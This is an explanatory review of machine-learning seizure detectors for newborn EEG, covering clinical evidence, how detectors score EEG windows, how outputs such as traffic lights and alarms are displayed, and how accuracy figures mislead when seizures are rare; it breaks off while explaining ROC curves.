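# AI seizure detection in newborn EEG for staff who are not EEG experts: accuracy, false alarms and reliance on simple outputs

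## Newborn seizures and the shortage of people who can read EEG

A neonatal seizure is an episode of abnormal, rhythmic electrical activity in a newborn's brain. Between 1 and 3.5 of every 1,000 babies born at term have seizures, which are the most common sign that something is wrong with a newborn's brain. Most seizures produce no movement that a nurse or doctor would notice, so diagnosis depends on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Few newborn intensive care staff can read an EEG, so research groups and companies have developed seizure detectors, software that estimates from the EEG whether a seizure is happening and shows the result as a trend line, an alarm, a coloured light or a plain yes or no. Whether staff who cannot check the EEG can safely act on that result depends on how often the software is wrong and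 how much each kind of mistake could harm the baby.

The International League Against Epilepsy, the main professional body in the field, defines a neonatal seizure by the EEG alone, as "sudden, repetitive, evolving stereotyped waveforms with a beginning and end" (quoted in Spagnoli and Pisani, 2024, *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*). Jerking limbs with no change on the EEG do not count. The League sets no minimum length, but researchers conventionally require 10 seconds, and experts disagree most about the shortest events. The word "evolving" is important because a rhythm that stays the same throughout is more likely to come from the pulse or breathing. In a seizure, the waves typically start small and fast, grow taller and slower as neighbouring neurons join in, and then stop.

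About 85% of newborn seizure cases follow an acute event. The most common cause in babies born at term is hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy (HIE), a brain injury from lack of oxygen and blood flow around birth. Ryan and Malhotra (2024), in *Electrographic monitoring for seizure detection in the neonatal unit*, put its share at 38%, with stroke at 18%, bleeding inside the skull at 12% and infection at 4%. In poorer countries, infection is the second most common cause. Low blood sugar and abnormal blood salt levels also cause seizures, which are treated by correcting those levels, usually without anti-seizure drugs. Missing a seizure can therefore also mean missing a stroke or meningitis.

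### Do the seizures themselves do harm?

Clinicians measure seizures by burden, the time a baby spends seizing, in total minutes or minutes per hour. Babies with a high burden tend to do worse later. It is much less clear whether the seizures cause this, because a badly injured brain is likely both to seize more and to develop poorly.

Kharoshankaya, Stevenson and colleagues (2016), in *Seizure burden and neurodevelopmental outcome in neonates with hypoxic–ischemic encephalopathy*, followed 47 infants with moderate or severe HIE to between two and four years of age. Having any seizure did not reliably predict death or disability, but having more than 40 minutes of seizures in total was associated with 9.6 times the odds of a bad outcome. When the researchers adjusted for the severity of the brain injury, as graded from the EEG a day after birth, the figure fell to 4.8 (confidence interval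 1.04 to 22.65), which is only just distinguishable from no effect. They also chose the 40-minute threshold because it best separated good from bad outcomes in these same infants, so it probably looks more predictive here than it would in others.

Later reviews differ on this link. *Neonatal status epilepticus* (2026) reports that in HIE it remains after adjustment for clinical severity, EEG background and brain scans, although the time the background EEG takes to recover is a much better predictor of the child's outcome. *Adverse long-term outcomes following seizures in non-asphyxiated term infants* (2025) attributes poor outcomes mainly to the underlying cause.

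In *Effect of Treatment of Clinical Seizures vs Electrographic Seizures*, Hunt, Liley and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 212 newborns to two groups. In one group, staff could see a simple brain monitor and treated seizures that appeared on it as well as those they saw in the baby. In the other, the screen was covered and staff treated only the seizures they saw in the baby. By two years, 44% of the infants in the visible-screen group had died or had a disability, compared with 31% in the covered-screen group, a difference that could be due to chance. Survivors in the visible-screen group also had cognitive scores 6.5 points lower, a gap harder to explain by chance.

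This is weak evidence against treating silent seizures. Hunt and colleagues had planned for 600 infants but stopped early, and they lacked complete outcomes for 40 of the 212. A bigger problem is that median seizure time was no lower in the visible-screen group (848 seconds, against 613 in the other group), so the trial cannot show whether reducing seizures helps. Harm from a high seizure burden is plausible and has some support, but nobody has yet shown that finding and treating more seizures improves a child's development.

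### Why watching the baby fails

Healthy newborns tremble, startle, hiccup and jerk in their sleep. Real seizures may have no visible signs, or may look like lip-smacking, a drifting gaze or a cycling movement of the legs. Treatment can make them even harder to recognise, because drugs often stop the movements while the electrical seizure continues. Clinicians call this uncoupling, and Ryan and Malhotra cite a study of 59 infants in which it followed first-line treatment in up to 58%.

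In *Defining the gap between electrographic seizure burden, clinical expression and staff recognition*, Murray, Boylan and colleagues (2008) measured how accurately staff recognise newborn seizures at the bedside. They recorded EEG and video together in 51 term infants at risk of seizures, starting within six hours of birth and continuing for up to three days, while experienced staff charted every seizure they believed they saw. Nine infants had a total of 526 seizures on EEG. The video showed visible signs of 179 of these (34%), and staff charted 48 (9%). Staff also charted 129 episodes with no seizure on the EEG, nearly three in four of all the episodes they charted.

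All 526 seizures came from nine babies, so one or two infants with very frequent seizures could shift those percentages considerably. *Electrographic Seizures in Neonates with a High Risk of Encephalopathy* reports a similar general pattern. In that study, 80% of the infants with seizures had some that were visible only on the EEG, and monitoring ruled out seizures in two-thirds of the infants who had suspicious-looking episodes.

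Bedside judgement did better in a more recent set of figures. EMJ's *Portable EEG Tools For Infant Seizure Care* describes 27 infants whom clinicians medicated before any EEG. Monitoring then confirmed seizures in 14 and showed none in 13. At most 13 were treated unnecessarily, because the drug may have stopped real seizures in some of them before the recording began.

### Two kinds of recording

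Continuous EEG (cEEG) is the reference standard. A technician cleans the skin and fixes about nine electrodes to set points on the scalp, usually adding a camera and sensors for heartbeat and breathing. The recording runs for a day or more, and a neurophysiologist, a specialist in reading such traces, interprets it. Cherian, Swarte and Visser (2009), in *Technical standards for recording and interpretation of neonatal electroencephalogram in clinical practice*, argue that newborn EEG is easier to read than its reputation suggests, because an immature brain produces only a few patterns. Even so, they list what is normal at seven ages between 27 and 44 weeks, and treat a mismatch of more than two weeks between the trace and the baby's age as abnormal. Bursts of activity separated by near-silence are normal in a very premature baby but a bad sign in one born at term with HIE. Sedatives lower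 the trace, and sucking, hiccups, ventilators and drip pumps all leave marks that a beginner can mistake for a seizure.

Amplitude-integrated EEG (aEEG) is the simpler alternative. The monitor takes the signal from two or four electrodes, keeps the frequencies between 2 and 15 Hz, turns the negative half of each wave positive, and compresses hours of recording into a single band on the screen. The band's height reflects the signal's strength, on a scale that is linear up to 10 microvolts and logarithmic above that. The band usually rises during a seizure.

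A short, weak or distant seizure may not raise the aEEG band at all. In a comparison in 62 term infants reported by Ryan and Malhotra, single-channel aEEG detected 258 of 510 seizures lasting over a minute and 6 of 157 lasting under 30 seconds. Adding a second channel raised these counts to 429 and 13. Many monitors can also show the raw EEG waves behind the band, which helps. Spagnoli and Pisani report that one- or two-channel aEEG without the raw waves detects 27–56% of seizures. Results also vary with the reader's training.

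Staff on the unit have to read aEEG themselves. *An international survey of EEG use in the neonatal intensive care unit* (Boylan, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2010) analysed 210 replies, mostly from Europe and the United States. Neurophysiologists read most full EEGs (72%), while neonatologists usually read the aEEG (80%). Only 9% of respondents felt very confident interpreting either, and half had no formal training.

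That survey is old, but the shortage has continued. Mescall, Dhamodaran and colleagues (2020), in *Current availability of cerebral function monitoring and therapeutic hypothermia equipment*, surveyed all 189 newborn units in the United Kingdom by telephone between December 2019 and July 2020, and all of them replied. Of the 57 intensive care units, 55 had an aEEG monitor, but 32 (56%) had no access to a formal EEG service outside working hours. These are the country's most specialised newborn units, so smaller hospitals are unlikely to have better access.

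The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's current guideline suggests continuous EEG (cEEG) for suspected seizures over observation, amplitude-integrated EEG (aEEG) or a brief EEG alone. That summary comes from extracts on *Guidelines and Recommendations for Neonatal and Pediatric Seizure Management*, a page from Ceribell, which sells EEG equipment. In *The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society Guideline on Indications for Continuous Electroencephalography Monitoring*, Wusthoff, Numis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the guideline, judged the expense justifiable where the result is likely to change a decision. However, an earlier review, *Optimal neuromonitoring techniques in neonates with hypoxic ischemic encephalopathy*, describes the society's monitoring guidelines as out of reach for some centres because they lack the staff and equipment.

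### Mistakes in both directions

Putting a cEEG machine beside every cot would not solve the problem. The best evidence for this is *Neonatal Seizure Management* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2022), which pooled data on 472 infants from two studies in eight European intensive care units. All the infants had cEEG, and staff could see both the raw channels and the aEEG at the cot side. Local doctors treated the infants as they saw fit. Neurophysiologists who did not know the infants' histories later marked every seizure in the recordings.

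| | Received medication | No medication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures on EEG | 143 | 11 | 154 |
| No seizures on EEG | 115 | 203 | 318 |
| Total | 258 | 214 | 472 |

Of the 258 infants who received an anti-seizure drug, 115 had no seizure anywhere in their recording. Fifty-eight of them received the drug only before monitoring began, and it may have stopped their seizures. The other 57 received at least one dose while the EEG was running. Eleven infants with seizures received no anti-seizure drug, and two of them had status epilepticus, meaning at least 30 minutes of seizures within a single hour.

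Treatment was also slow. Of the 154 infants with seizures, 26 (17%) received a drug within an hour of the first seizure, 23 (15%) between one and two hours, and 74 (48%) later than that. The remaining 31 had no drug after their seizures began. Rennie, de Vries and colleagues (2018), in *Characterisation of neonatal seizures and their treatment using continuous EEG monitoring*, had already reported on 214 infants from the same cohort. In that study, when doctors gave drugs, they did so within an hour of the start of a seizure episode only 11% of the time. None of the units had a standard routine for reviewing the EEG, and the neonatologists relied mainly on the aEEG display. All eight hospitals in the pooled cohort were specialist referral centres, and some of the infants were monitored with a seizure detector as part of a trial, so an ordinary unit might well do worse.

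Delaying treatment may matter. Pavel and colleagues compared 69 infants who had their first drug only after seizures began. Those who received it within an hour went on to have a median of 36 minutes of seizures over the first 24 hours, against 75 minutes for those who waited more than two hours. The researchers say only that treatment "may be time-critical", and they are right to be cautious. Babies whose seizures stopped on their own were less likely to get a late dose, and the comparison left out babies who never got one. The late group may therefore include a disproportionate number of babies whose seizures were always going to persist.

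Unneeded medication has drawbacks too. The usual first drug is phenobarbital, which 91% of the medicated infants in the European cohort received first. It works in roughly 40–60% of cases. In young rodents, phenobarbital and several other anti-seizure drugs kill brain cells and disrupt the formation of connections between them. Evidence in people is thinner. The cohorts that Pavel and colleagues cite for later cognitive impairment are of children exposed in the womb, which differs from receiving a few doses after birth and usually lasts much longer. Other drawbacks are more certain. Phenobarbital can depress the background EEG that doctors use to judge how badly the brain is injured. Rennie and colleagues also list longer intensive care, separation from parents, and complications of sedation and procedures.

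### The vocabulary of accuracy

The same table can be used to define the usual measures if each decision to medicate counts as a "flag" for seizures and each decision not to medicate counts as an "all-clear". Sensitivity is the share of infants with seizures whom doctors flagged (143 of 154, or 93%). Specificity is the share of infants without seizures whom doctors gave the all-clear (203 of 318, or 64%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that were right (143 of 258, or 55%), and negative predictive value is the share of all-clears that were right (203 of 214, or 95%). A clinician who cannot read the EEG sees only the flag or the all-clear, so the predictive values are the relevant measures for deciding what to do next.

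The 93% sensitivity is not directly comparable with the 9% from Murray and colleagues, because the first is a percentage of infants and the second is a percentage of individual seizures. In the per-infant figure, a baby who has forty seizures and receives one late dose is a success. Any accuracy figure should therefore be reported with its unit, whether infants, seizures or hours of recording.

A detector gives each moment of EEG a seizure probability between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when this passes a threshold, such as 0.5. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more seizures. "False detections per hour" is the number of separate false alarms per hour of one infant's EEG. For example, 24 false alarms in a 48-hour recording make 0.5 per hour, or six in a 12-hour nursing shift. *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel,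 Rennie and colleagues, 2020) uses the similar term "false detection rate" for a different measure, the share of flags that are wrong, which would be 45% in the table above.

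## How a detector turns EEG into an alarm or a coloured light

Most seizure detectors follow the same steps, whatever method they use to recognise a seizure. They clean the EEG signal, cut it into short windows, score each window, combine the scores into one number and compare that number with a threshold. Each step discards some information from the recording, which a clinician cannot recover from a coloured light alone.

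### From electrodes to one number

One well-documented detector is ANSeR (Algorithm for Neonatal Seizure Recognition), which a group at University College Cork developed and Pavel and colleagues later tested in a randomised trial. *Clinical implementation of a neonatal seizure detection algorithm* (Temko, Marnane and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works.

Nine electrodes on the scalp give eight channels. Each channel is the difference in voltage between two electrodes. For example, the channel labelled F4–C4 covers the right front of the head. The recorder measures each channel about 256 times a second. Seizure waves in newborns repeat between roughly 0.5 and 13 times a second, so the software removes anything much faster and keeps only 32 measurements a second. It then cuts each channel into eight-second windows, each overlapping the previous one by half. The windows are this long because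 brief rhythmic bursts that do not count as seizures are unlikely to fill them.

A classifier, the part of the software that has learned from examples, gives every window in every channel a score between 0 and 1. It scores the channels separately because a newborn seizure may involve only a small area of the brain. The scores fluctuate from one window to the next, so the software averages them over time. It takes the highest of the eight channel averages as the seizure probability for the whole head and compares this with the threshold. Finally, because averaging blurs the start and end of a seizure, the software extends each detection at both ends by a margin called a collar. *Neonatal seizure detection from raw multi-channel EEG using a fully convolutional architecture* (O'Shea, Lightbody and colleagues, 2021) uses for comparison a version of ANSeR with a one-minute average and a 30-second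 collar.

The averaging removes many false alarms, but it can also make the detector miss short seizures. Suppose a seizure lasts 25 seconds and scores 0.95, against 0.10 before and after it. Averaged over a minute, the probability peaks at about 0.45, below a threshold of 0.5. Even with perfect scores of 1 during the seizure and 0 otherwise, a seizure would need to last about 30 seconds to trigger an alarm, although the conventional minimum for a seizure is 10 seconds. For the same reason, a live alarm will usually sound at least half a minute after the seizure begins.

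Taking the highest probability from any channel keeps a small local seizure from being masked by seven quiet channels, but it also lets one faulty channel raise the probability for the whole head.

People choose the threshold. Temko and colleagues estimated that at 0.65 ANSeR would detect half of all seizures, with at most one false alarm every 10 hours. At 0.95 it would detect 30%, with at most one false alarm every 100 hours. The hospitals in the trial chose 0.5. In principle, the best threshold depends on how much harm a missed seizure does compared with an unneeded drug. As the previous section showed, neither harm is well measured.

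### Detectors built on hand-made features

The earliest detectors applied fixed rules, such as flagging any stretch of EEG that repeated itself regularly enough. O'Shea and colleagues cite a comparison of three such detectors, in which each caught some kinds of seizure but none was reliable enough for clinical use.

ANSeR, from the next generation of detectors, calculates 55 features for each window. These are numbers that engineers chose because they tend to differ between seizures and normal EEG. Some measure the strength of the signal, overall or within a band of frequencies. Others measure entropy, or disorder, which falls when a few regular rhythms replace the irregular background. With these 55 numbers as coordinates, each window is a point in a 55-dimensional space. During training, a support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates the windows that experts marked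 as seizures from the rest. A new window's score depends on which side of the boundary it falls and how far away it is.

*In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm* (Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues, 2016) examined what an early version of ANSeR detected and missed in recordings from 20 babies, ten of whom had seizures. The detector was more likely to detect seizures that were strong, long, highly rhythmic and present in many channels. Changes in frequency or wave shape during a seizure predicted detection less consistently. Because an eight-second window is too short to show much change, the detector made little use of the "evolving" part of the definition, which best distinguishes a seizure from a pulse or breathing.

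The false alarms fit this explanation. At a threshold of 0.5, breathing caused 48% of them and sweat 19%. Another 18% had no visible artefact (a signal from something other than the brain), and in most of those the baby's normal background was unusually rhythmic. At a threshold of 0.4, one baby accounted for 232 of the 278 false alarms from breathing. The Cork group then compared the probability with its recent level, so that a long run of breathing artefact no longer keeps it raised. This cut false detections from 0.42 to 0.24 per hour while the software still detected 70% of seizure time.

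### Networks that learn from the raw trace

A convolutional neural network (CNN) does not use features designed by hand. Its basic part is a filter, a short row of numbers called weights. In an operation called convolution, the software lays the filter over the start of the EEG trace, multiplies each weight by the measurement beneath it and adds the results. It then moves the filter along by one measurement and repeats the calculation.

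Take the weights −1, 2, −1. On any flat stretch they give 0. On the measurements 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 they give −5, 10, −5. The network sets negative results to zero, which leaves a 10 at the position of the peak. In general, the output at each position is

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the x's are three neighbouring measurements, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Nobody designs the weights. They start at random values, and training adjusts them.

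Each layer of the network contains many filters, and the next layer runs filters over their outputs. Between some layers the network also averages neighbouring values, which shortens the sequence. Later filters therefore respond to longer and more complicated patterns. *Neonatal Seizure Detection using Convolutional Neural Networks* (O'Shea, Lightbody and colleagues, 2017) describes a network of this kind that was about as accurate as the SVM. *Investigating the Impact of CNN Depth on Neonatal Seizure Detection Performance* (O'Shea, Lightbody and colleagues, 2018) tested an increase from 6 layers to 11. A filter in the last layer covers 1.5 seconds of EEG in the shallower network and 6.6 seconds in the deeper one. Slow seizure waves can take two seconds to complete a cycle, so the shallower network could not always cover a whole cycle, which may be why the deeper one did better.

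Training needs recordings in which experts have marked the seizures. The software compares the network's score for each window with the expert's marking, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The 2018 study used recordings from 18 babies with seizures. The researchers trained the network on recordings from 17 babies, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every baby had been the test case.

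They also trained it on equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure windows, although seizures took up only about a tenth of the actual recordings. A raw score of 0.5 would therefore correspond to about a one-in-ten chance of a seizure, even if the network were otherwise perfectly calibrated. A display that labels this score a "probability" can easily mislead users.

CNNs can need less storage and processing time than SVMs. According to O'Shea's doctoral thesis, *Neonatal seizure detection* (2020), the Cork SVM stores about 550,000 numbers, roughly 20 times as many as a ten-layer CNN. An SVM from Helsinki with more elaborate features took over four and a half hours to process one hour of EEG on an ordinary PC, while the CNN took less than a minute.

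The networks' errors, however, are harder to explain. In *A method for AI assisted human interpretation of neonatal EEG*, Gómez-Quintana, O'Shea and colleagues (2022) point out that a feature-based detector can at least show which feature contributed most to a mistake. O'Shea's thesis partly remedies this by tracing a network's score back to the stretch of EEG that produced it. The method linked one false alarm, with a score of 0.737, to the shape of the trace in the F4–C4 channel. O'Shea suggests that a display could use this method to show staff which electrode to reattach.

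Which approach works better depends on the baby. In the 2018 study, the deeper network was far more accurate than the SVM for one infant and clearly less accurate for another. A weighted average of the two scores gave more consistent results across babies than either score alone.

### When the label gives the time but not the place

Experts usually mark when a seizure starts and stops, but not which channels it appears in. Engineers call this a weak label. If they apply a weak label to all eight channels and the seizure is in only one, seven examples of ordinary EEG enter the training data as seizures. A strong label also gives the channel, but takes an expert much longer. The 18 Cork recordings contain 4,503 minutes of seizures, and only 617 of those minutes have strong labels.

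O'Shea and colleagues found a way to use the rest in their 2021 study. Their network applies the same filters to every channel and keeps only the highest result. During training, it has to detect a seizure in at least one channel, no matter which. This let the researchers train on more than 40 times as much EEG, and the resulting detector outperformed the SVM on the same babies.

In *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert-level seizure detection in neonatal EEG* (Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues, 2024), two neurophysiologists reviewed 6,487 hours of EEG from 202 newborns and marked each channel separately, a more laborious approach. This produced about 50,000 hours of labelled single-channel EEG, with 12,402 marked seizure events from 77 of the babies. The researchers all have ties to Cergenx, the Dublin company behind the Wave brain monitor, so they have a commercial interest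 in the outcome.

Their network adapts ConvNeXt, a design from image recognition. Its input is 16 seconds of one channel at 64 measurements a second, or 1,024 numbers. The network condenses every four numbers into one position, and four stages of processing then reduce the resulting 256 positions to 32. Each stage consists of repeated blocks. In each block, filters seven positions wide first detect patterns over time, each using the output of only one earlier filter. Two further layers then combine the filters' results at each position. Separating these two steps takes much less computing than doing both at once. Finally, the network averages the 32 positions and converts the result into one score.

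Developers can add more blocks, and more filters in each block, without redesigning anything else. Hogan and colleagues built five versions this way, from one with 6 blocks and 38,700 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to one with 36 blocks and 20.6 million parameters. Non-seizure windows outnumbered seizure windows by about 50 to 1, so in each round of training the researchers used all the seizure windows and a new random sample of five times as many non-seizure windows.

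More training data improved agreement with the experts by up to 50%, and larger networks improved it by up to 15%, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. However, the second-smallest network did worse than the smallest, and performance recovered only at larger sizes. Earlier groups had tried only small networks, which may be why they concluded that small ones worked best. The gains from size also levelled off on recordings from Helsinki. Hogan and colleagues think the two largest networks had learned something specific to babies in their first week of life, and some of the Helsinki babies were older. Only the largest network agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with one another on both outside sets of recordings.

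The steps around this network are simpler than ANSeR's. The software averages each channel's scores over 32 seconds, takes the highest channel and applies a threshold of 0.5, with no collar. With perfect scores, a seizure would need to last only about 16 seconds to cross that threshold. Because the network handles one channel at a time, it works with different numbers of electrodes and still performs well when some fail. Before scoring, the software removes stretches of zeros, which appear when the recorder tests its electrodes, and windows with extremely high voltages. A bedside display would need to show these gaps so that staff don't mistake a missing score for a low one.

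### The 2018 tablet and its traffic light

The traffic light goes back to a prototype from Cork, which O'Sullivan, Gomez and colleagues (2018) described in *Neonatal EEG Interpretation and Decision Support Framework for Mobile Platforms*. They designed it for hospitals with nobody to read an EEG. A conventional machine costs about €25,000, but the prototype used a €200 circuit board and dry electrodes, which need no gel or skin scrubbing. The board records a single channel and sends it by Bluetooth to an Android tablet. The user can move the electrodes to check different parts of the head. The tablet shows the trace, can play it as sound, and displays a traffic light controlled by a convolutional neural network (CNN).

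The network scores an eight-second window, moves forward by one second and scores the next. O'Sullivan and colleagues compared the 6-layer and 11-layer versions:

| | 6 layers | 11 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17,058 | 28,642 |
| Seizures detected at 0.5 false detections per hour | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| Time to process one window on the tablet | 115 ms | 283 ms |

The deeper network has 28,642 parameters. The layer sizes in the 2018 study by O'Shea and colleagues add up to this number, and O'Shea's thesis gives the same figure. The 286,422 in the prototype paper is a misprint. The deeper network is therefore less than twice the size of the shallower one, and its extra accuracy requires little extra memory. But it takes more than twice as long to run, which could matter on a cheap tablet that is also drawing the trace and playing the sound.

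The detection rates need more caution, and 83.2% should not be read as the accuracy of the traffic light. The rates come from the Cork recordings of 18 babies, made with eight channels and conventional equipment. The tablet has one channel and dry electrodes, which may not pick up a seizure elsewhere on the head.

The paper also does not give the probabilities at which the light changes colour, and the thesis adds only that the light follows the network's output. The researchers surveyed a few people without EEG expertise about the trace and the sounds, but never tested whether anyone understood the light or acted correctly on it.

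### Ten minutes on four displays

The prototype's light is one of four main ways to present a detector's output. A probability trend plots the probability over time. An alarm sounds when the probability crosses the threshold, usually with a marker on the recording. In the ANSeR trial, a laptop beside the cot showed the trend and sounded an alarm at 0.5, and a red marker appeared on the aEEG. Staff could also see the full EEG. A traffic light shows only the current colour. A binary result is simpler still, with a single yes or no for the whole recording.

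The table shows an invented ten-minute recording from a one-channel device. The probabilities are one-minute averages, and the times ignore the delay that averaging causes. The alarm threshold is 0.5. The colour thresholds, 0.3 for amber and 0.5 for red, are assumptions because O'Sullivan and colleagues published none.

| Minutes | What is happening | Probability trend | Alarm and marker | Traffic light |
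|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Normal background | Flat at 0.10 | Silent, no marker | Green |
| 2–3 | A 25-second seizure | Small peak at 0.45 | Silent, no marker | Briefly amber |
| 3–4 | Normal background | Back to 0.10 | Silent, no marker | Green |
| 4–6 | A weak two-minute seizure | Rises to 0.55 | Sounds, marker starts | Red |
| 6–8 | Breathing artefact | Rises to 0.90 | Marker continues | Red |
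| 8–10 | An electrode has come off | Drops to 0.02 | Silent, marker ends | Green |

The binary result at the end is "yes". If the recording had stopped after four minutes, the result would have been "no", even though the baby had already had a seizure.

The trend preserves the most information. A nurse who looks at it after ten minutes can see the small peak at minute two and ask someone to check the EEG at that point. Mathieson and colleagues recommend using the trend this way because a seizure too weak to set off the alarm may still produce a visible peak. The alarm with its marker doesn't show the peak at minute two, but it records when the detection began and how long it lasted. The traffic light keeps no history, so someone who arrives at minute nine sees green and can't tell that anything happened.

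Red also loses detail, because 0.55 and 0.90 produce the same colour and the seizure and the artefact merge into one four-minute event. The trend would separate them, but misleadingly, because the artefact scores higher than the real seizure. Mathieson and colleagues found that very regular breathing can produce very high scores in ANSeR. None of the four displays shows that the highest score came from the baby's breathing. To find that out, someone has to compare the EEG with a recording of the breathing.

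When the software keeps only the highest value across the channels, its output no longer shows which channel that value came from. The location can be useful, since repeated detections in a single channel suggest either a seizure confined to one area, as a stroke might cause, or a faulty electrode. Temko and colleagues designed a colour map with a row for each channel to show the location, but they expected staff to need training to read it.

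Green is the most ambiguous colour, because it can appear in at least three situations:

- **No seizure found.** The signal is good and the probability is low. Even then, the baby may be having a seizure that is too short or weak to detect, or in a part of the head that the electrodes do not cover.
- **Not sure.** If the light has only two colours and changes at 0.5, a probability of 0.45 looks the same as 0.02.
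- **Electrode off.** The software receives a flat signal and finds no seizure in it. A loose electrode can also produce rhythmic noise and turn the light red, so a bad connection can cause errors in both directions.

Software that rejects artefacts can also make the output ambiguous. In the interface that Temko and colleagues describe for the ANSeR trial, the trend turned from blue to red only if the probability crossed the threshold and the signal passed an artefact check. A high peak that failed the check stayed blue. Staff could still see the peak on the trend, but a light that followed the same rule would not change colour.

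### The case for a simple output

A detailed display is better only if staff can use the detail. A nurse who cannot read an EEG may gain little from knowing that a detection came from channel F4–C4. Many nurses also have several babies to watch, and a trend helps only when someone looks at it, whereas an alarm can bring a nurse to the cot.

Staff still need a threshold when the display shows the full probability. Temko and colleagues point out that a doctor who decides to ignore anything below 70% has set a personal one. With a fixed threshold, at least the same rule applies on every shift, and a hospital can find out in advance how many false alarms to expect.

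Temko and colleagues also showed displays to five neonatologists who had some experience of reading EEG. Each judged nine one-hour recordings four times, once with aEEG alone and once with each of three additions, all in random order. With aEEG alone, they recognised 67% of the recordings that contained a seizure. Adding a line that switched between yes and no raised this to 80%, and adding the probability trend raised it to 92%. Nobody reported a seizure in a recording that had none. Three of the five still chose the yes/no line as the most convenient display.

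With five doctors and nine recordings, the gap between 80% and 92% could easily be chance, and the recordings were easier than usual for the detector. Still, the result suggests that even a crude output can help, and that people may not perform best with the display they find most convenient. For the trial, the group chose a combined display, with a trend that changes colour at the threshold and lets the user click through to the EEG. That design is sensible where someone can read the EEG. Where nobody can, the most useful addition to a coloured light would probably be a separate signal for a poor recording, since a nurse can fix a loose electrode without EEG training.

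A fixed threshold is also the same for every baby. Temko and colleagues show traces from two babies in whom the seizure probability rises visibly during a seizure, but between different levels. A person watching the trend could notice both rises, but a single threshold would suit one baby better than the other. Temko and colleagues therefore argue that developers should measure accuracy in a way that matches the display. If it shows a trend, they can assess each baby separately and average the results. If it shows only a yes/no output, they should apply the same threshold to every baby, which would give a lower accuracy in this example. Accuracy at a shared threshold is the relevant figure for a clinician who sees only a light.

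## What accuracy figures mean when seizures are rare and experts disagree

Even with one threshold for every baby, a detector's accuracy figures can mislead a clinician about how far to trust its light. Seizures fill only a small share of most recordings, so a detector that is seldom wrong about ordinary EEG can still spend more time falsely red than correctly red. The reference answers are also uncertain, because they come from experts who mark the same EEG differently. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) examined how well common accuracy measures work under both problems. They used experts' markings of two sets of newborn recordings, and simulated markings with known right answers. Two of the four researchers, Hogan and O'Toole, work for CergenX, which makes the Wave monitor, so they have a commercial interest in how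 the field measures accuracy.

### How often a red light is right

In one simulation, Kljajic and colleagues held a detector's sensitivity and specificity at 90% and made seizures rarer, until there were 50 seconds of seizure-free EEG for each second of seizure. That ratio is realistic for monitoring over several days.

A recording might have 100 seconds of seizure and 5,000 seconds without. If the detector correctly flags 90 of the seizure seconds and wrongly flags 10% of the others (500 seconds), its light is red for 590 seconds. The newborn is having a seizure during only 90 of those seconds, or about 15%.

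Green is right much more often, for 4,500 of 4,510 seconds (99.8%). But a light stuck on green would be right for 98% of the same recording without measuring anything. That is higher than the detector's overall accuracy, which is 90% when red and green seconds are counted together.

The table shows results for the same detector on recordings with 100 seconds of seizure and different amounts of ordinary EEG. The 6-to-1 column roughly matches a set of short recordings from Helsinki, made because doctors suspected seizures. The 50-to-1 column matches a set of long recordings from Cork. The last two rows are summary measures, explained below.

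| Ordinary EEG to seizure | 1 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of true red | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Seconds of false red | 10 | 60 | 500 |
| Red is right | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Green is right | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| A light stuck on green is right | 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

A red light that is right 15% of the time is still informative. The chance that any given second is part of a seizure is about 2% before looking at the light, and a red light raises it more than sevenfold. That is a good reason to have someone look at the EEG, but not to give phenobarbital, since a nurse or doctor who took red as a diagnosis would be wrong about five times in six.

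These percentages are based on seconds rather than alarms. The 500 false seconds could be one false alarm from a breathing artefact that lasts about eight minutes, or fifty false alarms of ten seconds each. The odds are different for a yes/no result on a whole recording, because the share of infants who have seizures is much larger than the share of seconds that contain one. In the European cohort that Pavel and colleagues pooled, 154 of 472 infants had seizures. If a device had 90% sensitivity and specificity for identifying those infants, a "yes" would be right about 81% of the time. In a hospital where one monitored baby in 20 has seizures, a "yes" from the same device would be right about 32% of the time.

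Real detectors usually run at a specificity much higher than 90%, which lowers their sensitivity. *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm* (Tapani, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2022) tested an SVM from Helsinki on 28 infants, most of whom had had a stroke. Its median specificity was 99.8% and its median sensitivity 61%. With those figures, about 86% of the seconds marked red in the 50-to-1 recording would be seizure, but the detector would miss nearly 40% of the seizure time.

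Small errors can still add up by the time someone has to decide on treatment. The same researchers divided the recordings into 1,000 periods and asked which contained enough seizure to prompt treatment, meaning two seizures of 30 seconds or three minutes in total within two hours. According to the experts, 181 did. The detector flagged 254, of which 151 (59%) were correct. Tapani and colleagues correctly reported this as 87% accuracy, but a device that never flagged anything would have scored 82%.

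The odds that an alarm is correct can also change during one baby's recording. The Helsinki detector's median rate of false detections rose from 0.13 per hour in the first half of the recordings to 0.20 in the second half. By then many babies were recovering, and their EEG showed normal sleep patterns that were scarce in the training data. The same red light may therefore deserve less trust on the third day than on the first.

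### Why one popular measure does not move

Studies of newborn seizure detectors most often report the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and many report nothing else. To draw the curve, researchers plot the detector's sensitivity at every possible threshold against the share of ordinary EEG it wrongly flags (100% minus the specificity). The area is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen second of seizure a higher score than a randomly chosen second of ordinary EEG.

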